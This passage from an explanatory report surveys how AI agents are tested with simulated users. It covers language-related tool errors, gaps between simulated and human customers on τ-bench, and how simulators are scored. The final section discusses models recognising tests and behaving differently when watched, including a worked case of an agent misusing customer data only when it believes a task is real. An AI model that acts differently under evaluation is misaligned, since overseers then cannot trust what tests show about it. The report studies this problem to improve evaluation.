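| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |

This is an observation gap, because the user's language changes the text the agent receives but not how the service responds to a given call. Adding Chinese-speaking users to the simulator would reveal the problem, but adding timeouts would not. All three models did better in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is much rarer in training data. This may be because Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so a name copied unchanged from the request is more likely to match.

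Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* that further training on correct examples substantially reduced this kind of error. They also note that standard measures of tool use do not capture it.

Studies differ on which faults do the most damage. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) separately altered tool descriptions, user requests, tool output and running conditions in 15,456 test cases with seven models. Altered output did the most damage. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to the reward did the most harm. Each group chose how severe to make its faults, so the two rankings are hard to compare, and neither shows how often the faults occur in real use.

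### The same tasks with people

Transition probabilities are harder to get right for a simulated customer than for a database. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people and kept the agent the same.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. Every participant tried four of these 18 tasks with the same agent. To compare the results, the researchers calculated

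$$E = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\big|,$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts. The simulated average is 50%, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each simulated success rate. The two averages are less than five points apart, but $E$ was 15.1 points, so errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people in 30.8% of attempts. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people in only 39.0%.

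The way the researchers selected the tasks probably explains part of the first difference. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. So some of the "impossible" tasks were easier than they looked, and new runs with the same simulated customer would also have produced some successes.

The failures also had different causes. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated conversations. In the conversations with people, they blamed the agent alone in only 24.5% and the user in 62.2%, for example because of a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only simulated failures would learn little about how to help a confused customer.

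There is also no single typical customer to imitate. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customer also predicted results less accurately for the Black speakers, with an $E$ of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the white speakers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, covered all 165 tasks. They had 451 people, in three separate groups, play the customer and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

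Differences between the conversations may explain this. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages and a polite expression in 15.3%, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for GPT-4o. In the air purifier task, the simulated customer supplied its details in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person gave them only when asked and took eight. The researchers call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

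Their human figure may itself be too favourable. They used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly. This probably also removed some careless or impatient people, whom real companies have to serve.

However, a simulated customer can lower an assistant's success rate without being more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes work in which user models trained on real conversations lowered assistants' apparent performance, and interprets the drop as exposing hidden weaknesses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models built to imitate users or human behaviour, and found that assistants succeeded less often with all four than with human users. They attribute this mainly to the models' difficulty following task instructions. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the four models scored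 between 46.9 and 67.2, while the best general model scored 76.0 and one group of people compared with another scored 92.7.

Better instructions did not solve the problem either. In a 50-task trial, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration after errors. Its messages became less polite, but the error in predicted success rose from 18 to 29 points.

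The study also measured a reward gap, the mismatch between the automatic check and people's judgments. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that had passed. Even with perfectly simulated customers, the score would therefore measure something other than satisfaction.

### Predicting the next reply

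All these participants were role-playing, so none could decide that they no longer wanted the air purifier. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model each conversation up to a certain point, asked it for the customer's next message, and compared this with the real one. This comes close to comparing transition probabilities, because both replies follow the same history.

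Another language model sorted the replies into five stages, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). The simulated replies were on average 0.09 stages too high for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 too high for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, the share of resisting replies fell from 25.1% in reality to 13.5% in simulation, and the share of customers considering a purchase rose from 21.9% to 40.1%.

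Chen concludes that simulated customers cannot walk away, but sorting customers by what they did later exaggerates the effect. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far, and 50 are about to say "not now" while the other 50 are about to pay. Even a perfect simulator could not distinguish the two groups, so it would produce "not now" half the time in each. It would therefore show only half the non-buyers' real resistance and understate the buyers' interest, and these errors would cancel across all 100 customers. Chen's simulator overstated interest in both groups, so it was biased, but probably by less than the figures for non-buyers suggest.

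The same reasoning applies to Chen's attempted fix. When he told the simulated customers that they could be uninterested or impatient, the average error fell to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Chen takes this as evidence that instructions cannot fix the problem, but the pattern would be much the same if the instructions had made the simulator nearly accurate.

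### Choosing a simulated user

Testers also need a way to tell good simulated users from bad ones. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three existing sets of measures by introducing ten faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal or making the user approve broken work. These sets each detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, which is a serious fault when comparing agents, and their combined scores were better for users that accepted broken work.

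The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also chosen the faults. They then used these measures to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions. The simulated user that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like real users.

Two rankings of agents can also agree closely without providing any evidence about how the agents would perform with real people. In *GAUGE* (2026), a model judge ranked 25 agents from conversations with simulated users, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with one based on an objective measure of success. Both rankings came from the same conversations, so if the simulated users were too patient, that would affect both.

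Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. A tester could also use these matched runs to correct the simulated success rate with the methods from the previous section.

### When the agent recognises the test

A language model may notice signs of a test, such as an unusually polite customer or a company with only six employees, and act differently, whereas a tyre's grip doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. The test then measures a different policy from the one people will use, even if the simulator gets every transition probability right.

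Suppose an agent recognises a test with probability $r$, and fails with probability $f_1$ when it does and $f_0$ when it doesn't. The test measures

$$r f_1 + (1-r) f_0.$$

If the agent misuses a customer's data in 1% of the tasks it believes are real and never in a test it recognises, and $r$ is 0.8, the measured rate is 0.2%, the same fivefold understatement as in the kerb example. Tests can also overstate the rate if the agent behaves recklessly because it infers that its actions have no consequences.

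In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models recognise tests. They showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked it which were which. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the weakest models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. However, a larger share of the real transcripts were sessions with tools. Calling every chat a test and every session with tools real would score 60%, so part of the models' success may come from this difference in tool use.

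The researchers asked the question directly, so the result shows that the models can tell the difference, but not that they consider it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Both findings can be true because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

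Matched runs help only if the agent cannot tell that it is being tested in the real trials. Otherwise it may behave equally well in both, and the measured gap will be zero. Evaluators already face this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.
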